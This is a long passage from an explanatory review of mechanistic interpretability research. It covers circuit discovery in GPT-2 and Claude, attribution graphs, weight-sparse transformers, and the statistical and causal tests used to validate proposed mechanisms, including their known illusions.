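3. The S-inhibition heads get their information from heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name has already appeared. What these pass on is mainly the position of the first "John", not the name itself.

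The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, nearly a fifth of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference between the two names. The circuit also helped them find a weakness in the model. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, so that both names were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect.

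But the explanation had large gaps. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. An important part can therefore look useless if a researcher ablates it and measures only the output. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the two effects differed by almost as much as the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something the model uses.

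A bigger gap is the role of the MLP layers, which the researchers left for later work. GPT-2 small can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are ablated, so the two dozen heads are only part of the mechanism for one simple behaviour in a model that was small for its time.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Patching takes a separate run for every part or connection. This is manageable for 144 heads, but not for all the neurons of a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together using gradients, which measure how fast D changes when you nudge an activation:

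change in D ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

For example, if an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated change is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. Estimating the change for every activation in the network takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once. The estimate can be wrong if D does not keep changing at the same rate. If D stops falling once the activation reaches 3, the true change is −0.4 and the estimate is three times too large.

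Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used this estimate to score every connection and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They compared it with an earlier algorithm, ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and deletes those that make little difference. The estimate was much faster, and on two of three tasks it produced circuits closer to the ones people had found. But on a model small enough to test both ways, the estimates only loosely matched the results of actual patching (an R² of 0.27) and were typically about twice as large.

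The comparison also treats circuits found by people as correct. The circuit for names was one of these, so an algorithm could score lower for finding a head that Wang and colleagues had missed. Syed and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

They suggest using the estimate to narrow the search and then running ACDC on what is left. Other researchers have improved the estimate itself. One approach, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction to account for some curvature. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks heads and MLP weights by the gradient directions shared by paraphrases of a prompt, without using patching.

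These algorithms show how the parts of a circuit are connected, but not what each part does. Researchers still have to work that out, as Wang and colleagues did for the attention heads in their circuit.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building circuits out of transcoder latents, which are easier to label than whole heads or layers. Each resulting circuit is called an attribution graph and covers one prompt.

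The researchers first swap a model's MLP layers for a cross-layer transcoder. The resulting "replacement model" is a fairly crude copy. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded any where the original was wrong or very confident.

For each prompt, they therefore build a corrected copy. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token, and these corrections appear in the graph as unexplained error nodes. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream and the attention patterns, so each head attends to the same tokens as in the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes would guarantee a match however bad the transcoder was.

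With these things frozen, latents affect one another in a simple way:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" latent is 0.5, it adds 2 to the "Texas" latent's input. A latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

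Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the nodes and edges that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then manually group latents with similar roles.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

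The graph showed two paths to "Austin". On one, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a shortcut that skipped Texas.

Because the graph describes the corrected copy, the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the group that promotes naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

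They then suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This test is the most convincing because the two-step explanation predicts a specific new answer, which random damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce.

The tests support the outline of the mechanism better than its details. The researchers changed whole groups of latents and pushed them to negative values instead of just switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their graphs predict how each individual latent affects the others, but these experiments don't test predictions that are so much finer.

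Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Where the graphs fail

Frozen attention is one of the main reasons for failure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model will probably predict "Sally". The graph shows information flowing from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it omits the interesting part, which is that a head attended to "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" earlier. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues' graph showed that Claude answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

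Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When the researchers scrambled the spelling and capitals in a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused.

A third problem is that the transcoder may reproduce a layer's output through different steps from those the original model uses. On a prompt about Copenhagen, graphs built from per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a single step. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the reinforcement does occur in the original model, the graph misrepresents how it happens.

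To measure this kind of error, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences compounded from layer to layer, so a graph's predictions are much less reliable across many layers.

### Adding attention and removing the transcoder

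*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added attention patterns to the graphs. A head's score for an earlier token can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token. In the "Aunt Sally" case, such a pair could link a feature at the current "Aunt" to a feature at "Sally" that records that "Aunt" came before it. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

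Anthropic also released open-source tools for making attribution graphs, and researchers from five organisations published replications and extensions through Neuronpedia.

Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons themselves, so they didn't need a transcoder. They treated each neuron's gate, the attention patterns and the rescaling factors as constants when computing gradients, which made it easy to calculate one neuron's influence on another. They used this approximation only to find circuits, which they then tested in the original model.

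The main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of this behaviour. Setting everything else in the MLP layers to its average left the model's preference for the right verb about as strong as before, while setting those 200 neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. SAE latents had done better than neurons in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the values an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and each value mixes the outputs of many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

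Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. A graph made of neurons has no reconstruction errors to fill in, but frozen attention is still a problem. The subject-verb agreement scores cover only the choice between two forms of a verb, not why the model predicts a verb there.

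Each of these studies starts with a chosen behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead searches on a large scale for groups of neurons, to find behaviours that depend on only a few neurons. It describes an earlier method that found thousands of circuits made of SAE latents without a target chosen in advance.

### Training a network to have simple circuits

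Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. Over the first half of training, they lowered the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many of those numbers.

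The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each. They gave every neuron, attention channel (one of the numbers a head works with) and connection point to the residual stream an on-off switch. They then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few parts on as possible. They held anything switched off at its average value.

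The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which a model would get if it always gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given target, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

### Nine weights that close a quotation

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, each of which is a single weight, so a person can follow the whole computation:

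1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Call it the detector.
2. A second neuron in that layer becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Call it the classifier.
3. In a later layer, an attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a number from the current token by a number from the earlier one. The first is always positive here, and the second comes from the detector. The head therefore attends to the opening mark.
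4. The head copies the classifier's value from there to the current token. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

This is a gears-level explanation, meaning that it lets you predict what happens when you change one part. If you reversed the sign of the classifier, for example, the head should still find the opening mark, but the model should close the text with the wrong kind of mark.

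The researchers tested each circuit by ablation. They set every node outside the circuit to its average over the training data, and the model could still do the task. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, the model did much worse. So each circuit was both sufficient and necessary for its task, at least by this measure.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that this test is stricter than the one used for GPT-2's circuit for names. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same template, so their averages preserved anything the sentences had in common, such as grammar. Averaging over all the training data removes that shared information. Causal scrubbing, a still harder test, replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with real ones from other inputs, and Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass it.

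They also used a circuit to predict mistakes. To decide whether a list is inside another list, one model averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. They therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

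### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to compete with the best dense ones.

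The examples are also simple, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked easy to interpret by hand. Even so, the task uses only nine of the 41 connections between the main parts of the quotation circuit and the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter for other text. For the circuit that counts brackets, the main parts have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. These explanations cover how a model does one task, and the parts involved may also do other things.

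The larger problem is that each sparse model is trained from scratch, so understanding it doesn't explain an existing dense model, even if the two give similar answers. To connect them, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

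The researchers then found the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridges can carry some meaningful changes, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the sparse model's circuit. Both experiments used models with only four layers.

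Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a large model only on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything the model can do.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) tested whether single weights have a meaning of their own, rather than studying circuits chosen for particular tasks. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did in sparse models, including one of OpenAI's. The fraction was far lower in dense models, including Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Interpreting a network weight by weight therefore still requires either training it to be interpretable or first finding a better way to divide up an ordinary network's weights.

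## What tests can show that a proposed mechanism is wrong?

Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by ablating everything outside it, and then by ablating only the circuit. Most circuit tests are versions of these two. The results depend on what replaces the ablated parts, what the researcher measures and which inputs they choose, and a wrong explanation can pass both tests.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

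A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. It is necessary if the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour without it. Let m be the model's average score on a task, such as a logit difference. Write m(all) for the intact model, m(none) for the model with every part ablated, m(circuit) for the circuit with everything else ablated, and m(rest) for the model with only the circuit ablated. Then:

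sufficiency = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

necessity = [m(all) − m(rest)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

If the intact model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4.6, and the rest of the model without the circuit 2, then the circuit's sufficiency is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and its necessity is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

The whole network gets a perfect score on both measures, so a useful circuit must also be small. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual condition for a minimal circuit. If d measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the whole model's, then removing any part k must make it worse:

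d(C without k) > d(C), for every part k in the circuit C

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns such conditions into statistical tests and applies them to published circuits. One circuit, which helps a model write documentation for Python functions, passed the minimality test. But two of the circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they matched the model, so they contained unnecessary parts.

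Requiring a circuit to be minimal can also remove too much. If two heads do the same job, a circuit containing both isn't minimal, because removing either one makes no difference. There are then two minimal circuits, each with only one of the heads, and neither describes the network, which has both.

Researchers don't always use "sufficiency" and "necessity" in the same way, so it is safer to check what a researcher changed than to rely on the label. For example, researchers often describe copying clean activations into a corrupted run as a test of sufficiency, but Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to such tests, treats it as evidence of necessity. According to the guide, a high score doesn't show that the copied part is special unless random parts score lower.

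### One head, three ablations

Suppose a model's logit difference on some set of prompts is D = 0.5 + (h − 10), where h is the output of one attention head. The model is right when D is positive. On half of the prompts h is 9 and on the other half it is 11, for reasons unrelated to the question. Here is what happens under each kind of ablation:

| Ablation | Value of h | Average D | Prompts answered correctly |
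|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Zero | 0 | −9.5 | 0% |
| Mean | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Resampling (value from a random other prompt) | 9 or 11 | 0.5 | 50% |

Judged by accuracy, the head seems vital under zero ablation, harmful under mean ablation and irrelevant under resampling. The conclusion also depends on the metric, because mean ablation doubles the accuracy but doesn't change the average logit difference.

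Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. When researchers say that a head doesn't matter, they usually mean that its output carries no relevant information, not that the model would work with the output deleted. For example, the rest of the model may depend on a head's output being about 10, but not on whether it is 9 or 11. Resampling keeps the output in its usual range and breaks only its connection with the prompt.

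The choice of inputs can hide a mistake completely. A circuit that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun will pass any test made of sentences like "The keys are", but it will fail on "The keys next to the counter are" because "counter" is singular.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped prompts and showed how much the choice of corruption matters. Lan and colleagues warn that changing the metric can reverse which parts rank as most important.

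### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation tests whether the parts outside a circuit matter, but it does little to test a researcher's claims about the parts inside. Causal scrubbing tests both by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that should work equally well if the claims are true. For example, if a part computes only one property of the input, its activations on any two inputs that share the property should be interchangeable.

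Redwood Research gives an example in which a model reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows these swaps:

- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
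- B's activation can't come from (8, 0, 4), because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. It could come from (1, 9, 2).
- C's activation can come from any input.
- D's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because the combined answer is also yes.

A is also supposed to ignore the second and third numbers, so whatever reaches A from those can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all the allowed swaps at once, choosing at random among the inputs that qualify. If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed model should do about as well as the original. The researchers report:

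loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

where L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs.

One test of this method used a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. In the proposed explanation, two attention heads check that the text starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. A hypothesis that detailed how the first two heads work recovered 88% of the loss, and one that detailed the third recovered 84%. A hypothesis that detailed both recovered only 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps (up to 51 inputs contributed to a single run here), so it has more chances to fail. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a precise one that is closer to the truth.

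The method revealed more about induction, the mechanism behind the "Aunt Sally" prediction. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in the second layer attends to tokens marked with the current one. In a model with two attention layers, this account recovered only 35% of the loss. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the second head compare three tokens in a row and to include other routes for the information.

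The 86% figure is hard to interpret, and one author later admitted being confused about what the numbers mean. An explanation that recovers part of the loss may be right apart from some details, or "so wrong as to be basically useless" for safety work. The author suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. It can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. It may also fail to detect that a hypothesis omits components that counteract the mechanism. For example, GPT-2's circuit for predicting names includes heads that make the right answer less likely. If a hypothesis leaves out these heads, the swaps scramble their output, and the resulting gain in performance can hide a loss caused by an error elsewhere in the hypothesis. Redwood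 Research proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see how much the score changes.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing tests predictions about which changes should leave the output alone. Causal abstraction also tests predictions about how the output should change. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of this approach.

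The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the proposed algorithm is used to predict the result. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces the activations thought to encode one of the algorithm's variables with their values on a source input, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

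Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a task in which the input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Here is a simplified version of their hand-built network for inputs of 0 or 1:

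h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

The answer is yes if y is 0. Suppose we think h₃ and h₄ together record whether the second pair matches.

With (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base, the hidden values are (0, 0, 1, 0), so y is 1 and the answer is no. With (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source, the hidden values are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the answer is also no. If we copy h₃ and h₄ from the source into the base, the algorithm has two matching pairs, so it predicts yes. The network's hidden values become (0, 0, 0, 0), and it answers yes. Neither input gives that answer by itself, so this is better evidence than a swap that only reproduces an answer one of the inputs already gave.

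One swap isn't enough to test a claim, though. Suppose someone wrongly claims that h₂ and h₃ hold the information about the second pair. Copying those two values also gives (0, 0, 0, 0), so the claim passes. It fails if the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), because the hidden values become (0, 1, 0, 0) and the network outputs no.

The variables in a proposed mechanism seldom correspond to neurons in a trained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a reversible map φ that translates the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and translates the result back into activations. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the two-pairs task failed the test when they looked for the variables in groups of neurons, but passed when they allowed a rotation. A drawback is that the map is itself trained to pass the test.

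### Many explanations can pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Researchers ran every possible subset of a network's neurons and connections as a separate network, and 85 of these subsets, or circuits, computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The same neuron can have more than one label. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only values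 above 1.5 do.

They also worked from algorithms to the network. They took two ways to compute XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

There were 159 ways to place these algorithms in the network with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, but still many. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

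These counts exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two, and a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself to be counted, which is weak evidence of what it does inside the intact network. But the two XOR algorithms do have different steps, and both passed the interchange test. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

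### How a flexible map can invent a mechanism

The problem gets much worse if the map φ can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network that does the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has an activation that leads to it. The map can then act as a lookup table. The activations identify the inputs, the inputs determine the algorithm's answer, and the map supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer.

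This also happens in practice, even when the network can't do the task. The experiments used the sentences about two people from the GPT-2 work and an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. In Pythia language models with random weights, a flexible map reached an IIA of 100%. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With rotations, IIA followed the model's ability more closely.

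Many researchers took this as a reason to use only linear maps. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also make a network appear to have a mechanism it lacks. Their example is the absurd rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

Suppose a model's state has two coordinates. The gender coordinate g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the number coordinate n is −1 for both, because both are singular. The model writes "are" if n is positive and ignores g. Now translate the state into new coordinates:

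p = g

q = n − 1.5g

To translate back, g = p and n = q + 1.5p. For "man", p is −1 and q is 0.5. Copying p from the "woman" sentence changes p to +1 and leaves q at 0.5, so n = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the model writes "are". The model never uses gender here, and the swap changes the verb only because the map adds 1.5p to n. Yet the result looks like proof that gender controls the verb, and it is even an answer that neither sentence gives.

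Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for the absurd rule in Pythia-1b, and a more worrying one in Llama-3.1-8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, so a researcher might reasonably expect the model to have a "carry" variable. Rotations did not find one. A map with one small extra linear step did, and swapping its "carry" coordinate changed the model's answer by 10, as predicted. Yet ablating the two directions the map used reduced the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

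The researchers then moved the model's state along those two directions and recorded its answers. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, inputs already lie in the region that produces their own answer. For the parasites, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the output. This is a useful extra check because it shows where the inputs lie before anyone intervenes.

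Makelov and colleagues had described a similar patching illusion in 2024. A patch can combine a direction that the model ignores with a dormant one, which ordinary inputs don't activate but which would change the output if activated. Defenders of DAS replied that an explanation can still be correct if it uses a direction that later layers ignore, since a real representation may partly overlap with such directions. That is a fair reply to the general objection, but it doesn't apply to the connection between gender and verb number, which nobody thinks is real.

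### Backup behaviour

Illusions can make a wrong explanation pass a test. Ablation tests can also reject a correct explanation, because other components may take over from the ablated ones, as they did when GPT-2's name movers were ablated. The small drop in performance after ablating the "carry" directions is therefore strong evidence that Llama doesn't use them, but it isn't conclusive.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain region in zebra finches where temporary silencing stops the song at once, while permanent damage disrupts it only for a while. In mice, researchers silenced a region that holds a planned movement. Its activity soon recovered when they silenced it on one side of the brain, but not when they silenced it on both, so each side must have been able to restore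 the other. The equivalent test for a network is to ablate suspected backups together and measure the effect on intermediate parts as well as on the output.

### Replies

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different quantities but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues accept that a non-unique explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It is less helpful for someone who wants to know how the model will behave on untested inputs, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the untested ones.

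Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map makes the interventions work, but they count the algorithm as a good explanation only if it predicts behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair for sameness, the same method should work on arrows. The flexible maps do badly on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on names it hadn't seen in training, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low. Parasite features are harder to catch because they worked on held-out examples of the same kind, so the new cases have to differ in some way that matters to the hypothesis.

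Another reply is to restrict the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This would rule out the map in the gender example, which depends on lengthening vectors. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that a pure rotation can produce parasites under stricter conditions, and a tighter limit risks missing features that a network stores in a complicated way. Nobody has a principled way to choose the limit without already knowing how the network represents information.

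The dead-salmon paper proposes treating interpretation as statistical inference. An explanation would be an estimate with stated uncertainty, and researchers would test it against named alternatives. For the XOR network, they would report which algorithms still fit the evidence and which experiment is most likely to distinguish them. I think this is the most useful of the replies because it doesn't require anyone to settle what a network "really" implements.

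### The dispute over group operations

Two research teams experimented on the internals of the same small networks and published different algorithms to explain how they worked. The task came from group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, in which every element can be undone. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual example, S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, so the full table of combinations has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. In that paper's setup, the network trains on 40% of them and has to work out the other 8,640.

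In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement, so the network could multiply them and then select the rearrangement whose matrix best matches the product.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues argued instead that the networks use cosets. These are sets of rearrangements that share a property, such as sending object 2 to place 4. If one rearrangement sends object 2 to place 4, and the next moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, together they send object 2 to place 1. Enough facts like this identify the answer without any matrix multiplication.

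Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The network does contain the matrices, but they act on a small set of learned vectors, and each matrix only rearranges those vectors. For S₅, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Sorting the 120 rearrangements in S₅ by where they send one of these vectors gives five cosets, so the two accounts describe different aspects of the same structure.

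The formula is compact enough to follow. To score a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y, the network approximately computes a sum of terms like this one:

score(z) = −Σ (b · R b′) × ReLU(a · b − a · b′)

The sum runs over every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, and a is a fixed vector. R is the matrix for undoing x, applying z and undoing y, in the order that makes these operations cancel out if and only if z is correct.

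If z is correct, R leaves every vector unchanged. The dot product b · R b′ is then 1 when b and b′ are the same vector and −0.25 when they differ. The ReLU factor is zero when they are the same, so the terms that would have lowered the score disappear. If z is wrong, R moves some vectors onto others. Some pairs with a positive ReLU factor then have a dot product of 1, and the minus sign makes those terms lower the score. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score, as long as the five values of a · b are all different.

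Wu and colleagues tested their explanation with compact proofs, the method that Gross and colleagues had used on networks that find the largest number. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far ahead the correct answer is, and works out the most the real network could differ. For 45% of the networks trained on S₅, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times as fast as trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

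This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, at least for those networks. For the other 55%, either the guarantee was too loose or the network does something else. A threefold reduction is also small for a network with a single hidden layer. Still, the proof provided evidence of completeness that several rounds of interventions hadn't, because it counted everything an explanation left out against it.

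### Networks with known answers

A researcher can also test the methods on a network whose mechanism is already known. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the program specifies how the network works, a circuit-finding method that misses a step in the program is wrong.

Compiled networks are unnaturally tidy. Each variable has its own directions, most weights are zero, and nothing resembles the 11 densely connected neurons that ARC couldn't explain. Failure on a compiled network is evidence against a method, but a method that succeeds there may still fail on an ordinary network. InterpBench (2024) aims for more realistic networks by using interchange interventions to train them to follow a chosen circuit. The resulting weights look more natural, but researchers still choose the mechanism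 in advance, and ordinary training might never produce one like it.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models. One part scores methods on finding circuits. The best methods there were attribution and training switches to turn off parts of the model. The other part scores methods on finding a given variable, where DAS did best and SAE features did no better than plain neurons.

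Using ordinary models makes the benchmark more realistic, but their true mechanisms aren't known. For example, MIB proposes the "carry" variable as something Llama might plausibly compute. A benchmark that rewards high IIA would rank the parasitic map above the rotations that correctly found little. MIB can show which methods let a researcher control a model, but a high score doesn't prove that the proposed variable exists in the model.

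### What a convincing validation would report

Lan and colleagues use the group-operations dispute to argue that the field needs a way to audit its claims. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and corrections to a paper at any time, and where readers can trace each claim to the experiments it depends on. They want common guidelines to develop from this platform, but warn against treating a completed checklist as proof. Hu and colleagues focus on the reasoning, and ask researchers to distinguish evidence that a part matters from evidence of what it does.

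Taken with the failures above, their proposals suggest that a report should include:

- the behaviour, the range of inputs and the operation that each part is supposed to perform, stated precisely enough to settle which activations can be swapped
- sufficiency and necessity under more than one kind of ablation, metric and set of corrupted prompts, with the unexplained remainder
- the same analysis on a network with random weights, on scrambled labels and on random circuits of equal size
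- at least one rival explanation, and an experiment on which the two predict different results
- which internal quantities should change after an intervention, and which should stay the same
- the effect of ablating suspected backups together
- for any trained map, how flexible it is, whether it works on new kinds of input, and whether the model uses the same directions when nobody intervenes
- results on a random sample of cases, including the failures
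- which parts of the explanation survive when someone retrains the network from a different random start

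## How much effort does an explanation take, and can AI agents supply it?

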